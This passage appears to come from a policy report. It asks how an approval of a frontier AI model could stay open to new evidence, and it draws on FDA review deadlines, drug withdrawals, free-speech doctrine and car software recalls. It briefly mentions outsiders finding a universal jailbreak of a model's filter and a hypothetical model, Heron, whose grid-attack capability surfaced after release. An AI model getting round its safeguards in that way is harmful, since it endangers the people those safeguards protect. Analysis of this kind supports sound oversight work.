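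He relied first on *Corner Post*. The states say that the FDA's decisions undermine their abortion bans, and they couldn't have suffered that injury before the bans took effect, in August 2022 in Texas and May 2024 in Florida. They also claim costs for emergency care, but only from the last six years. On this reasoning, a state can restart the time limit for challenging a 26-year-old approval by passing a new law that conflicts with it.

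O'Connor's other reason was that the FDA had reopened the matter itself. It is reviewing mifepristone's safety, and a government lawyer had told the states that the possible outcomes ranged from lifting the special restrictions to withdrawing the approval. The states' brief, attached to GenBioPro's *Notice of Supplemental Authority Under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 28(j)* (2026), argued that this reopened the old decisions to legal challenge, and the judge agreed. That looks like a stretch, because the doctrine he quoted applies when an agency reconsiders its original action "in a subsequent decision", and the FDA has not yet made one. This is also one trial judge's ruling at an early stage. If it survives, though, it gives agencies a reason not to re-examine their decisions, because an honest review would let every opponent who had missed the deadline challenge the original decision.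 A regulator with doubts about Heron might keep them to itself for the same reason.

O'Connor refused to dismiss the case but paused it until the FDA finished its review or until 1 December 2026, whichever came first. Wiessner (2026) reported for Reuters that both the states and the FDA had agreed to a pause. In October the FDA said it expected to finish in March 2027, according to Law360's *FDA Expects Mifepristone Safety Review Results By March*.

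In a separate case, Louisiana challenged only the 2023 change, so the six-year limit was not an obstacle. That case shows how an open challenge can affect people who rely on a decision. A district judge declined to block the change while the FDA was still reviewing it. On Friday 1 May 2026 the Fifth Circuit suspended the change nationwide, and on Monday 4 May a Supreme Court justice provisionally restored it. Ten days later the full Court restored it for the rest of the appeal. The suspension lasted only a weekend, but it took effect at once, and GenBioPro told the Supreme Court that it had caused immediate confusion in urgent medical decisions.

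None of these rulings treated the age of the approval as a limit on the FDA itself. The district judge in Louisiana paused the case so the agency could finish its review, and the Fifth Circuit noted that its order would not interfere with that review. The judges disagreed about which outsiders could still object and what should happen in the meantime.

Politics can still affect a regulator's second review. Florida and Texas call the earlier approvals political, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered the current review, which CBS News' *FDA's abortion pill safety review continuing into next year* describes as controversial.

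### Would free-speech law require a short review?

American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, which means government control of speech before publication. If releasing a model counts as speech, a rule that makes developers wait for a licence could be treated as prior restraint.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as an order forbidding a newspaper to print a document, from an administrative one, such as a licensing scheme. To justify a classic restraint, the government must show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. They expect courts to treat licences for AI models as administrative restraints, which are easier for the government to justify but require four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court and the burden of proof on the government.

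The requirement for a prompt decision comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Supreme Court required the censor either to license a film or to go to court within a "specified brief period". If the same rule covered AI models, the law would need a fixed and probably short review deadline, though no court has decided how many days an evaluation of a frontier model may take.

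Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not a model's trained parameters, which nobody reads as a message. They rely partly on a nonbinding 1999 appeals court opinion about encryption software. They think the amendment also protects text that people produce with a model. The safeguards don't apply if a court finds a licensing scheme neutral about content, and courts have often upheld rules on computer code for that reason. A test of whether Heron can break into a power grid is arguably about conduct, while a rule about which questions Heron's filter must refuse looks more like a rule about content. Mark and Scher expect real licensing schemes to contain both.

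Even on the reading most favourable to developers, the doctrine limits how long the government can keep a speaker waiting, but doesn't make a licence a permanent right. An order in month eight to take Heron offline would be a new restraint, which the regulator would have to justify with evidence and bring before a judge quickly. A review with no end date is therefore much more vulnerable under free-speech law than a continuing power to act on new findings.

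### Outsiders and the regulator

Worries about rivals and litigation costs support barring outsiders from challenging a decision after the review window ends. Most of the argument from reliance does too, since drug companies complain far more about lawsuits than about the FDA. The window for an AI model should at least be long enough for outside researchers to test it after its release.

Closing a decision can make it harder for outsiders to get a mistake corrected. An outside team discovered what Heron could do, and a regulator may be slow to admit its own mistake. A law could bar late lawsuits over the original approval but still let anyone submit new evidence, require the regulator to give a reasoned answer, and allow a short period to challenge that answer in court.

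The case for preventing the regulator from reopening a decision is much narrower. Officials might use an open decision as leverage, and it is unfair to withdraw an approval because a new official takes a different view of the same facts. These are good reasons to stop a regulator from reversing itself on an unchanged record, and US nuclear rules take a broadly similar approach by limiting new demands on existing plants. But these reasons do not justify making the regulator ignore the water-plant finding.

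## What do fixed deadlines do to the quality of a review?

A review deadline can stop officials from putting off a decision, and free-speech law might require one for AI models. But reviewers who have to finish by a certain date may skip work that would have changed their minds. The best evidence comes from drug regulation, where researchers have compared the timing of approvals with later safety problems. Drugs that the FDA approves just before a deadline seem to have more of these problems, but it is less clear that the deadline causes them.

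### The drug-review clock

According to BIO (2026), the biotech industry's trade association, the median FDA drug review took 29 months in the late 1980s, and more than 70% of new medicines went on sale abroad first. Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Under the act, drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's drug reviews, and in return the FDA commits to finishing most reviews by a target date.

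The first targets were 12 months for a standard drug and six for a "priority" drug, such as one for a disease with no satisfactory treatment. The standard target fell to ten months in 1997. The FDA's current *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* commits the agency to act on 90% of applications for new drugs on time. The clock starts 60 days after an application arrives, so a standard review can take about a year. The FDA may extend a target date by three months, once per review cycle, if the company submits major new material. The proposal for 2028 to 2032 keeps the ten- and six-month targets, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes for 2028-2032*.

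The FDA can "act" on an application by refusing it. If the date passes without a decision, the company still has to wait, whereas merging companies may complete their deal once the waiting period ends. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted in 2008 that no law requires the FDA to meet the target. The pressure to meet it is mostly financial. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) explains that an agency that missed its targets could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay its staff. One late drug matters much less, and once its date has passed, it can no longer count towards the 90%, so reviewers have less reason to hurry.

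The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, KFF Health News reported. The deadlines probably explain only part of the drop, because the fees also paid for more reviewers.

### Approvals just before the deadline

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems, which they defined as a later withdrawal by the FDA or a new black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label. They first put the rates at 14% for these drugs and 3% for others.

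The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. Three of its staff, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, wrote to the journal, and Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, though he said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 showed severe problems with 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before a deadline, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

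Researchers usually express such a gap as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event in two groups. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The rounded percentages give an unadjusted odds ratio of about 5 before the correction and 3.4 after it. The corrected figures amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Even if rushing caused the whole difference, it would account for only about nine drugs in 13 years, although one widely used drug can harm many people.

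In a later, larger study of 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, Carpenter and colleagues estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still under review in each month. Under the six-month target, the approval rate for priority drugs was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, and it fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. Before 1992, the rate had been lower in month six than in months four and eight. When the target for standard drugs moved from 12 months to ten, approvals in month ten jumped, although the fall after month ten was not statistically significant. This pattern would be hard to explain without the deadlines.

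The safety comparison covered 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved earlier or later, and adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of drugs already treating the disease and the company's experience.

| Later event | Odds ratio, near-deadline drugs v. others |
|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 |
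| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 |
| A dosage form taken off the market | 1.54 (not statistically significant) |

Near-deadline drugs also had more safety alerts. Withdrawals are so rare that the withdrawal figure, which looks the most dramatic, must be based on only a few drugs. The results varied somewhat with the statistical method, but near-deadline drugs did not do significantly better in any of the checks.

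A few hurried weeks could make an approved drug more dangerous because reviewers settle the label, including the doses and warnings that doctors rely on, near the end. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". The agency also consulted its outside expert committees less often for drugs under deadlines. Among those drugs, it may have consulted them even less often for near-deadline drugs, but the difference was significant in only one of two statistical models.

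### Hurried reviewers or harder drugs?

Hard drugs may take longer to review. Reviewers might approve an easy drug in month five and argue over a hard one until the last week, and the hard one might later cause problems that another month of review would not have revealed.

A 2017 *JAMA* study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, summarized in HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics*, offers some support for this. The study followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or their products) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Of these, 32% had at least one safety event after approval. The 123 events included three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 FDA safety communications. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

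Products that the FDA approved near a deadline had safety events at 1.90 times the rate of others, but those reviewed in under 200 days had them at 0.46 times the rate of slower ones. Speed alone therefore doesn't seem to be harmful. Easy products seem to get through early, though reviewers may still rush the hard ones when time runs out. *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports that Downing and colleagues advised caution about these associations.

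Nardinelli contributed to two other studies that give less reason to blame deadlines. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in how often they received black-box warnings. That doesn't contradict Carpenter's results, because deadlines could push approvals of drugs with safety problems into the last two months without increasing the number of such drugs. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, by Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), found that priority drugs and drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval were more likely to have serious problems later. Most other easily measured facts from the review did not predict these problems. The researchers concluded that reviewers might not be able to avoid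 them with the data they currently receive. If so, more time to review the same data would not help much.

Calendar dates provide a better test, because they have little to do with how hard a drug is to assess. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in several countries approve far more drugs in December than in any other month. In the United States, about 15% of approvals come in December, compared with 8% if they were spread evenly. American approvals also rise in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year. No formal target explains this, so the researchers suspect that officials are trying to finish pending work before the year ends or a holiday begins.

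Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported side effects than comparable drugs. The gap remained in the American data after adjustments for market size, and December drugs were no more novel than others. To check whether companies were timing their riskiest applications, Cohen and colleagues used application dates to work out which drugs should have been due in December. Those drugs had no more reported side effects than the rest. So rushing looks like a plausible cause, although the drugs actually approved in December could still differ in unmeasured ways.

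They also estimate that rushed December reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the EU. That estimate deserves much less weight than the 20% figure. Its low end comes from multiplying the extra reports by the share that involve a death, and a report records only a suspicion that the drug was responsible. They acknowledge that rushing could do some good if regulators are normally too cautious and patients get useful drugs sooner. Among other remedies, they propose holding December approvals for a second look in January. A regulator of AI models could do the same with any approval granted in the last few days of a review.

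None of these researchers could assign approval dates at random, so they can't rule out that the late approvals were harder cases. They also studied only approved drugs, which leaves out patients who went without a drug that the FDA wrongly refused. The outcomes are imperfect measures of harm too, since a new boxed warning may mean that a drug is dangerous or that somebody is watching it closely. Downing told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that the analysis couldn't show whether regulators were finding the "right number" of problems. A regulator could test the effect of deadlines more clearly by giving randomly chosen applications two extra months and comparing what happened later.

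For AI, what happens when a review runs out of time may matter as much as how long the review lasts. Suppose the team examining Heron had seen a worrying but unfinished result on day 44 of 45. With the FDA's options, they could have refused approval, or extended the review if the company supplied major new data. If silence counted as approval, Heron would have gone on sale the next day.

### How much would a challenge window catch?

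Downing's median of 4.2 years also gives a rough idea of how much evidence would arrive in time for a challenge. Suppose that a challenge window opens on the day of release and that discoveries come at a constant rate, meaning that each undiscovered problem has the same chance of coming to light every day. If half of all eventual discoveries take longer than $m$, the share that arrives within a window of length $t$ is

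$$1 - 2^{-t/m}$$

| Challenge window | Median 60 days | Median 2.2 years | Median 4.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 90 days | 65% | 7.5% | 4% |
| Six months | 88% | 15% | 8% |
| Five years | nearly 100% | 79% | 56% |

The middle column uses a result from *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, which covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster route between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 later had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. A quarter of the first actions came within 1.3 years. At the constant rate the formula assumes, a quarter would have come within about 0.9 years. Early discoveries were therefore slower than assumed, so short windows would have caught even less than the table suggests.

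Downing's median of 4.2 years is probably too short as well, because the study stopped in February 2017 and some of the 222 products will have had their first safety event since then. If we assume a constant rate of events and exactly 11.7 years of follow-up for every product, the true median is about 6.8 years, and a 30-day window would catch only about 0.8% of eventual findings. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study with a similar result, in which half of new black-box warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

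However, these studies use the dates of official actions, and the evidence for a warning often exists before the warning is issued. An outsider with early reports of harm might be able to file a challenge years before the FDA changes the label.

Nobody has measured a comparable median for AI, and it would probably vary widely by type of problem. Drug risks surface slowly partly because most of the main trials have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, as The Hospitalist reports. A popular AI model can reach millions of people in its first week, so users may find common faults quickly. Outsiders found a universal jailbreak within about a week in Anthropic's second filter trial, while the company took 72 days to notice the false police tip. These cases make a median of 60 days plausible for some problems, but they are far too few to establish one.

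Heron doesn't fit a constant rate at all, because outsiders had nothing to find until the new tools appeared.

Short product lives also complicate the comparison with drugs. With a median of 4.2 years, only about 15% of the eventual findings would arrive within a year of release. If the developer withdrew the model after that year, a 90-day window would have caught about a quarter of the findings that came while it was in use. That is better than 4%, but the window would still have missed most of them.

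The table can't be used to judge testing before release, because it counts only problems that the reviewers missed. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, and a good review finds 90 of them while a poor one finds ten. If the median time to discover a missed flaw is 60 days, about three of the remaining ten flaws would be found during a 30-day challenge window after the good review, and about 26 of the remaining 90 after the poor one. The share is 29% in both cases, even though the good review found nine times as many flaws.

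Testers also work differently from the public. They may have specialists who know what to look for and a model with its safeguards switched off, but they can't watch millions of people use it. So when US officials reportedly cut planned government access before release from 90 days to 30, the share of problems that testers could find did not necessarily fall from 65% to 29%. To estimate how many more problems testers could find in the other 60 days, someone would have to give them models with known flaws and record how long they took to find each one.

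## How does drug regulation keep an approval open to new evidence?

An American drug approval has no end date, and the FDA can revisit it at any time. The agency needs that power because the median time from approval to a first safety event in Downing's study was 4.2 years. But until 2007, it had few options between asking a company to change something and trying to take the drug off the market.

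### Vioxx and the 2007 amendments

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, on 20 May 1999. Merck also ran a trial with about 8,000 arthritis patients to find out whether Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. The results came in during 2000. Vioxx was gentler, but 0.4% of the patients who took it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial couldn't rule this out because no patients took a placebo.

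The FDA's outside advisers discussed the result in February 2001, but a warning didn't reach the label until April 2002. The agency could not order a company to change a label, so it had to negotiate the wording. FDA (2013) said these negotiations were often protracted and that it had few tools for ending them. Merck voluntarily withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial that did have a placebo group found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among people taking the drug. A team led by David Graham, an FDA scientist, later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

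Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act in 2007 after several well-publicised drug withdrawals, according to *New FDA Requirements for Post-Marketing Studies and Clinical Trials*, by the law firm Fish & Richardson. Vioxx was the best known of these drugs. The Act lets the FDA require new studies, order label changes and restrict how doctors and pharmacies supply a drug already on sale. The agency can use these powers when it learns of "new safety information", which the law defines broadly. A trial, a report of harm, a published paper or a new analysis of old data can be enough. The main powers took effect on 25 March 2008.

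### From a report of harm to a new label

Much of the new evidence reaches the manufacturer first. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires companies to review everything they learn about harm to users, from any source and any country. If a case is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it to the FDA within 15 calendar days of learning of it. Serious cases include deaths, hospital admissions and birth defects. A case is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list the harm or lists only a milder version. Most other cases go into reports that the company files quarterly for three years and then annually.

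Doctors and companies can report a harm without showing that the drug caused it, and filing a report doesn't count as a company's admission that it did. The reports therefore include many coincidences. They also miss a lot of real harm, since doctors mostly report voluntarily. They don't record how many people took the drug without trouble either, so the FDA can't use them to calculate how often a drug causes harm.

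The FDA built Sentinel, a database network, after a 2007 law required it to. Insurers and health systems keep their patients' records on their own computers, run the FDA's queries and send back the results. The agency can then compare, for example, how often strokes occur among people taking two different drugs for the same condition.

If Sentinel can't answer the question, the FDA may require the company to study it. FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* lists three permitted purposes: to assess a known serious risk, to follow up signs of one, or to look for an unexpected one. The burden at this stage is on the agency, which must first find that reports and Sentinel will not be sufficient. Before it demands a clinical trial, it must also find that a cheaper kind of study would not be sufficient.

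A label change requires less. Once the FDA believes that new safety information belongs on the label, the company has 30 days to propose wording or explain in writing why no change is warranted. The two sides may then talk for up to 30 days. After that, the FDA has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply. Unless the FDA extends the talks or the company appeals, the whole process should take about 90 days, compared with the 14 months between the advisers' meeting and the Vioxx label change.

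The agency can also impose a restricted-use programme, which might limit a drug to trained prescribers, certified pharmacies or patients who have regular blood tests. Mifepristone has such a programme. The agency can impose one after approval only if it determines from new safety information that the programme is needed for the drug's benefits to outweigh its risks. The company then normally has 120 days to propose a plan, according to the U.S. Code.

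### Withdrawal

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* allows the FDA to move to withdraw an approval on several grounds, including if the data show that the drug is unsafe or if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. The FDA can also do so if new evidence, taken together with the old, means that the drug is no longer shown to be both safe and effective.

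New evidence includes tests by new methods and tests by methods that nobody thought applicable at the time of approval. A similar rule for AI would cover the tests of Heron in month eight. But an official who simply interprets the original file differently would find most of these grounds hard to use.

The company can ask for a hearing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose; oral and written testimony; burden of proof* requires whoever contests a withdrawal at a formal hearing to prove that the product is safe or effective. So although the FDA needs new evidence to start the process, doubt counts against the company once it has started.

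The FDA normally has to offer the company a hearing before it withdraws an approval. But if the health secretary finds an imminent hazard to public health, the secretary can suspend the approval immediately, and the company gets an expedited hearing afterwards. The government used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug, and has rarely used it since. Usually the FDA asks the company to give up the approval voluntarily, which avoids a hearing.

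### Late follow-up studies

At the end of September 2024, companies had 1,636 required studies open, and 489 of them (30%) were off schedule, according to FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*. The share rises to nearly half if we exclude the 616 studies that aren't due to start yet and so can hardly be late. The FDA counts those 616 as on schedule when it emphasises that most studies are on schedule.

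| Reason for the study | Open | Off schedule | Share of all open | Share without those not yet due to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety risk | 885 | 218 | 25% | 40% |
| Use in children | 620 | 252 | 41% | 66% |
| Confirming an accelerated approval | 113 | 19 | 17% | 23% |
| All (including 18 for drugs approved on animal evidence) | 1,636 | 489 | 30% | 48% |

Even these figures overstate how many studies in children finish on time, because when the FDA grants an extension it treats the new date as the original one. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, used the dates in the approval letters instead. Of 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies had completed 24% on time and 55% overall. Unfavorable findings also took longer to reach doctors. Labels changed an average of 5.7 years after approval when a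 study supported use in children, but 8.3 years after approval when it showed that a drug lacked safety or benefit in children.

Most studies are eventually closed, but not always with an answer. Companies had 1,636 studies outstanding when the 2007 law passed, and FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* found only 34 of them still open in late 2024. The FDA's drug centre closed about a quarter of its share by releasing companies from the obligation, usually because the study had become impractical or pointless.

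Some delays aren't the company's fault, since it's hard to recruit patients who might get a placebo when their doctor can already prescribe the drug. But a company with a product on sale has little reason to hurry a study that could end those sales. The 2007 law capped fines for a continuing violation at $10 million in a single proceeding, before adjustments for inflation, which is little compared with what a successful drug earns.

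A delay in confirming an approval may be a warning that the drug offers less benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* looked at 102 cancer approvals that companies eventually confirmed, and found that confirmation came faster for the drugs that benefited patients most.

### Makena

Makena was a weekly injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one premature baby. The FDA gave it accelerated approval on 3 February 2011. This route lets the agency approve a drug for a serious condition based on a stand-in measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. For Makena, the stand-in was birth before 37 weeks, and the real benefit would be healthier babies.

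Makena's approval rested on a trial with 463 women. FDA's *Presentation by the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research* reports that 37% of those who received Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The trial meant to confirm this result enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries and found no benefit. In that trial, 23% of women on Makena and 22% on placebo gave birth before 37 weeks. Serious complications or death affected 5.4% of newborns in the Makena group and 5.2% in the placebo group.

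That trial had begun in 2009, before the approval, but the last patient's final visit was in October 2018. *Makena Withdrawal* (Brennan, 2019) reports that AMAG, which had bought the drug in 2014, took in more than $1 billion from it in the meantime. The company announced in March 2019 that the trial had failed, and the FDA took another four years to end the approval.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
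|---|---|---|
| Company announces the failed trial | March 2019 | |
| FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | 5 October 2020 | 19 |
| FDA agrees to hold a hearing | 18 August 2021 | 10 |
| Hearing | 17–19 October 2022 | 14 |
| Withdrawal | 6 April 2023 | 6 |

The longest gap came before the formal process started. In October 2019 the FDA's outside advisers agreed unanimously that the trial had failed to confirm a benefit, but they voted only nine to seven to withdraw the drug. Doctors had no other treatment to offer these patients, and several advisers who practised obstetrics wanted to keep the drug available while researchers gathered more data.

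*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes the dispute that followed. Covis, which had acquired AMAG, argued that the second trial had recruited women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States. It proposed keeping Makena available to a high-risk group while it ran another trial. The drug centre found no group that benefited in its analyses and expected a new trial to take at least ten years. The two sides spent more than a year on document requests, the wording of questions and the membership of the advisory committee.

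At the hearing, several committee members pointed out that nobody had proved Makena ineffective either, and one abstained for that reason. But the legal test was whether the evidence showed that the drug worked, and the committee voted 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market during another trial. The FDA might well have lost if it had needed to prove that Makena was ineffective.

Doctors could prescribe the drug throughout, and Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval Reform Target* raised the question of whether the FDA needed more power to curb a company's advertising during such a period. FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* acknowledged that, even after the withdrawal, doctors might keep using the limited supply already in doctors' offices and pharmacies.

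The main complaint about Makena was that it didn't work, and the FDA would presumably have moved faster if the drug had been killing people. Even so, four years was a long time to take to act on the failed trial, because the evidence was unusually clear and the company had agreed to that trial at the outset.

### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the procedure for accelerated approvals on 29 December 2022, but the new rules exempted withdrawals already under way, including Makena's. The FDA can now require the confirming trial to be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. If the trial fails, the company gets a written explanation, a meeting and an appeal to the commissioner or a deputy, and the public can comment. The company can no longer demand the kind of hearing that took up much of the Makena case.

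The first withdrawal under these rules took nearly two years less than Makena's, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*. The FDA proposed withdrawing Pepaxto, a blood-cancer drug, in July 2023 and finished in February 2024. This was an easy test of the rules because the manufacturer had already stopped selling the drug in the United States.

The reform doesn't do much about trials that were already late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) followed 161 American cancer drug approvals based on trials without a comparison group. By August 2025, companies had confirmed 71 and the FDA or the companies had withdrawn 23, after an average of 5.0 years. Of the 67 still awaiting confirmation, 18 had passed their deadline.

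### Europe's five-year renewal

Under European Union rules in force since the mid-2000s, a new medicine's first authorisation lasts five years. The company must apply for renewal at least nine months before the authorisation expires, and regulators then weigh the medicine's benefits and risks again. Once renewed, the authorisation normally has no end date, though regulators can order a second five-year term if they have safety concerns. Medicines approved on incomplete evidence get a conditional authorisation, which the company must renew every year.

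European regulators have always supplemented the five-year renewal with regular safety reports from companies and the power to open a review at any time. With the renewal alone, problems found during the first term would have waited an average of two and a half years for review.

The European Commission's 2023 proposal for new pharmaceutical legislation would largely abolish the renewal by making authorisations open-ended from the start, unless regulators had a specific safety reason to set a five-year limit. The Commission presented this as a way to cut paperwork. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on the wider package in December 2025. The best-known expiry date in medicine may therefore disappear, because regulators who receive evidence continuously find that a fixed re-examination adds little. The yearly renewal of conditional authorisations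 is easier to defend, since a specific question about each of those medicines is still unanswered.

### An FDA for AI?

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider requiring approval for frontier AI models, and recommends several steps they should take first. It draws on a more cautious paper, *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, who also led the studies of FDA deadlines. They think simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of some harms, the risks can spread beyond the user, and many companies may contribute to one system. Neel Guha and colleagues go further in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They doubt that licensing is technically feasible at present and worry that it would protect large companies from competition.

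These objections are mostly about the decision to approve, but they also matter after approval. A drug's molecule stays the same, so a heart attack in year five is evidence about the drug the FDA approved in year one. An AI developer may have changed the model, the filter and the tools several times by then, so a regulator would need to know which combination was running when something went wrong.

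It would also be hard to say whether a given number of incidents was too many. Investigators could see the problem with Vioxx because they knew how often heart attacks happen without it. There is no similar background rate for attacks on power grids by AI models. For more common problems, such as bad medical advice, AI developers are better placed than drug companies. They can randomly assign users to an old or a new version and compare the results within days, without having to recruit people willing to take a placebo.

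The comparison between drugs and AI only partly holds for records. Prescriptions, pharmacy sales and hospital visits leave records that Sentinel can search, and the person harmed is usually the one who took the drug. A company that runs a model on its own servers may have an even fuller log of what users asked for, but the person harmed may never have heard of the model. A water plant's staff could report an attack without knowing that Heron wrote the code, so someone would have to match their report with the developer's log. An open-weight model may have no such log.

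A reporting deadline like the FDA's would be easy to apply to AI. A 15-day rule would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by 27 August 2026 at the latest, two weeks before it did.

The FDA's experience with follow-up studies is a reason for some caution about approving an AI model on condition that the developer tests it further. Developers would have the same reason as drug companies to delay the tests. A regulator could make delay cost the developer money by letting the permission lapse if the results didn't arrive, as Europe does in effect with its yearly renewals. This would be fairer for AI than for drugs, because a developer can usually run more tests without waiting for patients to enrol or babies to be born.

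The withdrawal procedure is far too slow to copy for AI. A developer might release and retire four models in the time the FDA took to act on Makena's failed trial, and even the seven months for Pepaxto would be most of a model's commercial life. The power to suspend before holding a hearing looks more useful. Under FDA regulations, a hazard can be imminent before anyone has been hurt, if the danger is serious enough that it shouldn't continue while the parties argue. Under that definition, a regulator could have restricted Heron in month eight, as soon as it had confirmed the researchers' result.

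## How do software recalls correct products already in use?

Car makers in the United States don't need government approval of a car's safety before they sell it, unlike drug companies, which need the FDA's approval before they sell a new drug. Car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. US car safety therefore depends heavily on their continuing duty to report and repair defects in cars people are already driving. Many of those repairs are now software updates sent over the internet, which makes car recalls a useful guide to how well AI developers might correct systems already in use.

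### Sale without approval

Tesla's Cybercab is a robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that the car met every applicable standard and began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened an audit of the certification the same day, but Tesla did not have to wait for the result before starting service. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers, among other things, how far the certification relied on Tesla's judgment that some standards didn't apply to such a car.

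A car can meet every standard and still have a defect. NHTSA tells car owners that manufacturers must fix anything that creates an "unreasonable risk to safety". In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal use. The court counted failures caused by owners' abuse if the company could have foreseen it. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer couldn't escape responsibility just by blaming users for predictable misuse.

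Once a company determines that a safety defect exists, it has five working days to tell NHTSA, and it must then notify owners and offer a free remedy. The remedy need not be free for cars first sold more than 15 years before the notice. A company can delay the start of the five-day limit by putting off deciding that it has a defect. General Motors had known about a faulty ignition switch for roughly a decade when it began recalling the cars in 2014. It paid a $35 million fine, the largest the law then allowed, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

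NHTSA can demand documents, test vehicles and order a recall if it finds a defect, but it seldom has to order one because companies usually agree first. About half of its investigations lead to a recall, according to RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*. If a company fights an order, the government has to prove the defect in court, so doubt favours the car maker, whereas at an FDA withdrawal hearing it counts against the drug company. Outsiders can petition NHTSA to investigate at any time, but courts won't normally review a refusal.

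### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot steers a Tesla and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. In 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which cars using it had hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla soon sent out an update to help Autopilot recognise emergency lights, without calling it a recall. In a response quoted by Teslarati, NHTSA reminded Tesla that companies must notify the agency and start a recall when they find a safety defect. An update without a recall may work just as well, but it gives the regulator no stated defect to check the repair against.

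NHTSA eventually found at least 13 fatal crashes to which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently contributed. On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled an estimated 2,031,220 cars, essentially all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot, although it said it disagreed with the agency's analysis. The defect was that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to stop drivers from misusing it, even though no part had broken, so it resembles a failed safeguard on an AI model more closely than most recall defects do.

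NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five changes in the update:

- an optional setting that lets drivers turn on Autopilot with one pull of a lever, so that if they override the steering by accident, the whole system switches off and the car slows noticeably
- stricter attention checks near traffic controls away from highways
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot comes on
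- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail the attention checks
- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in two models

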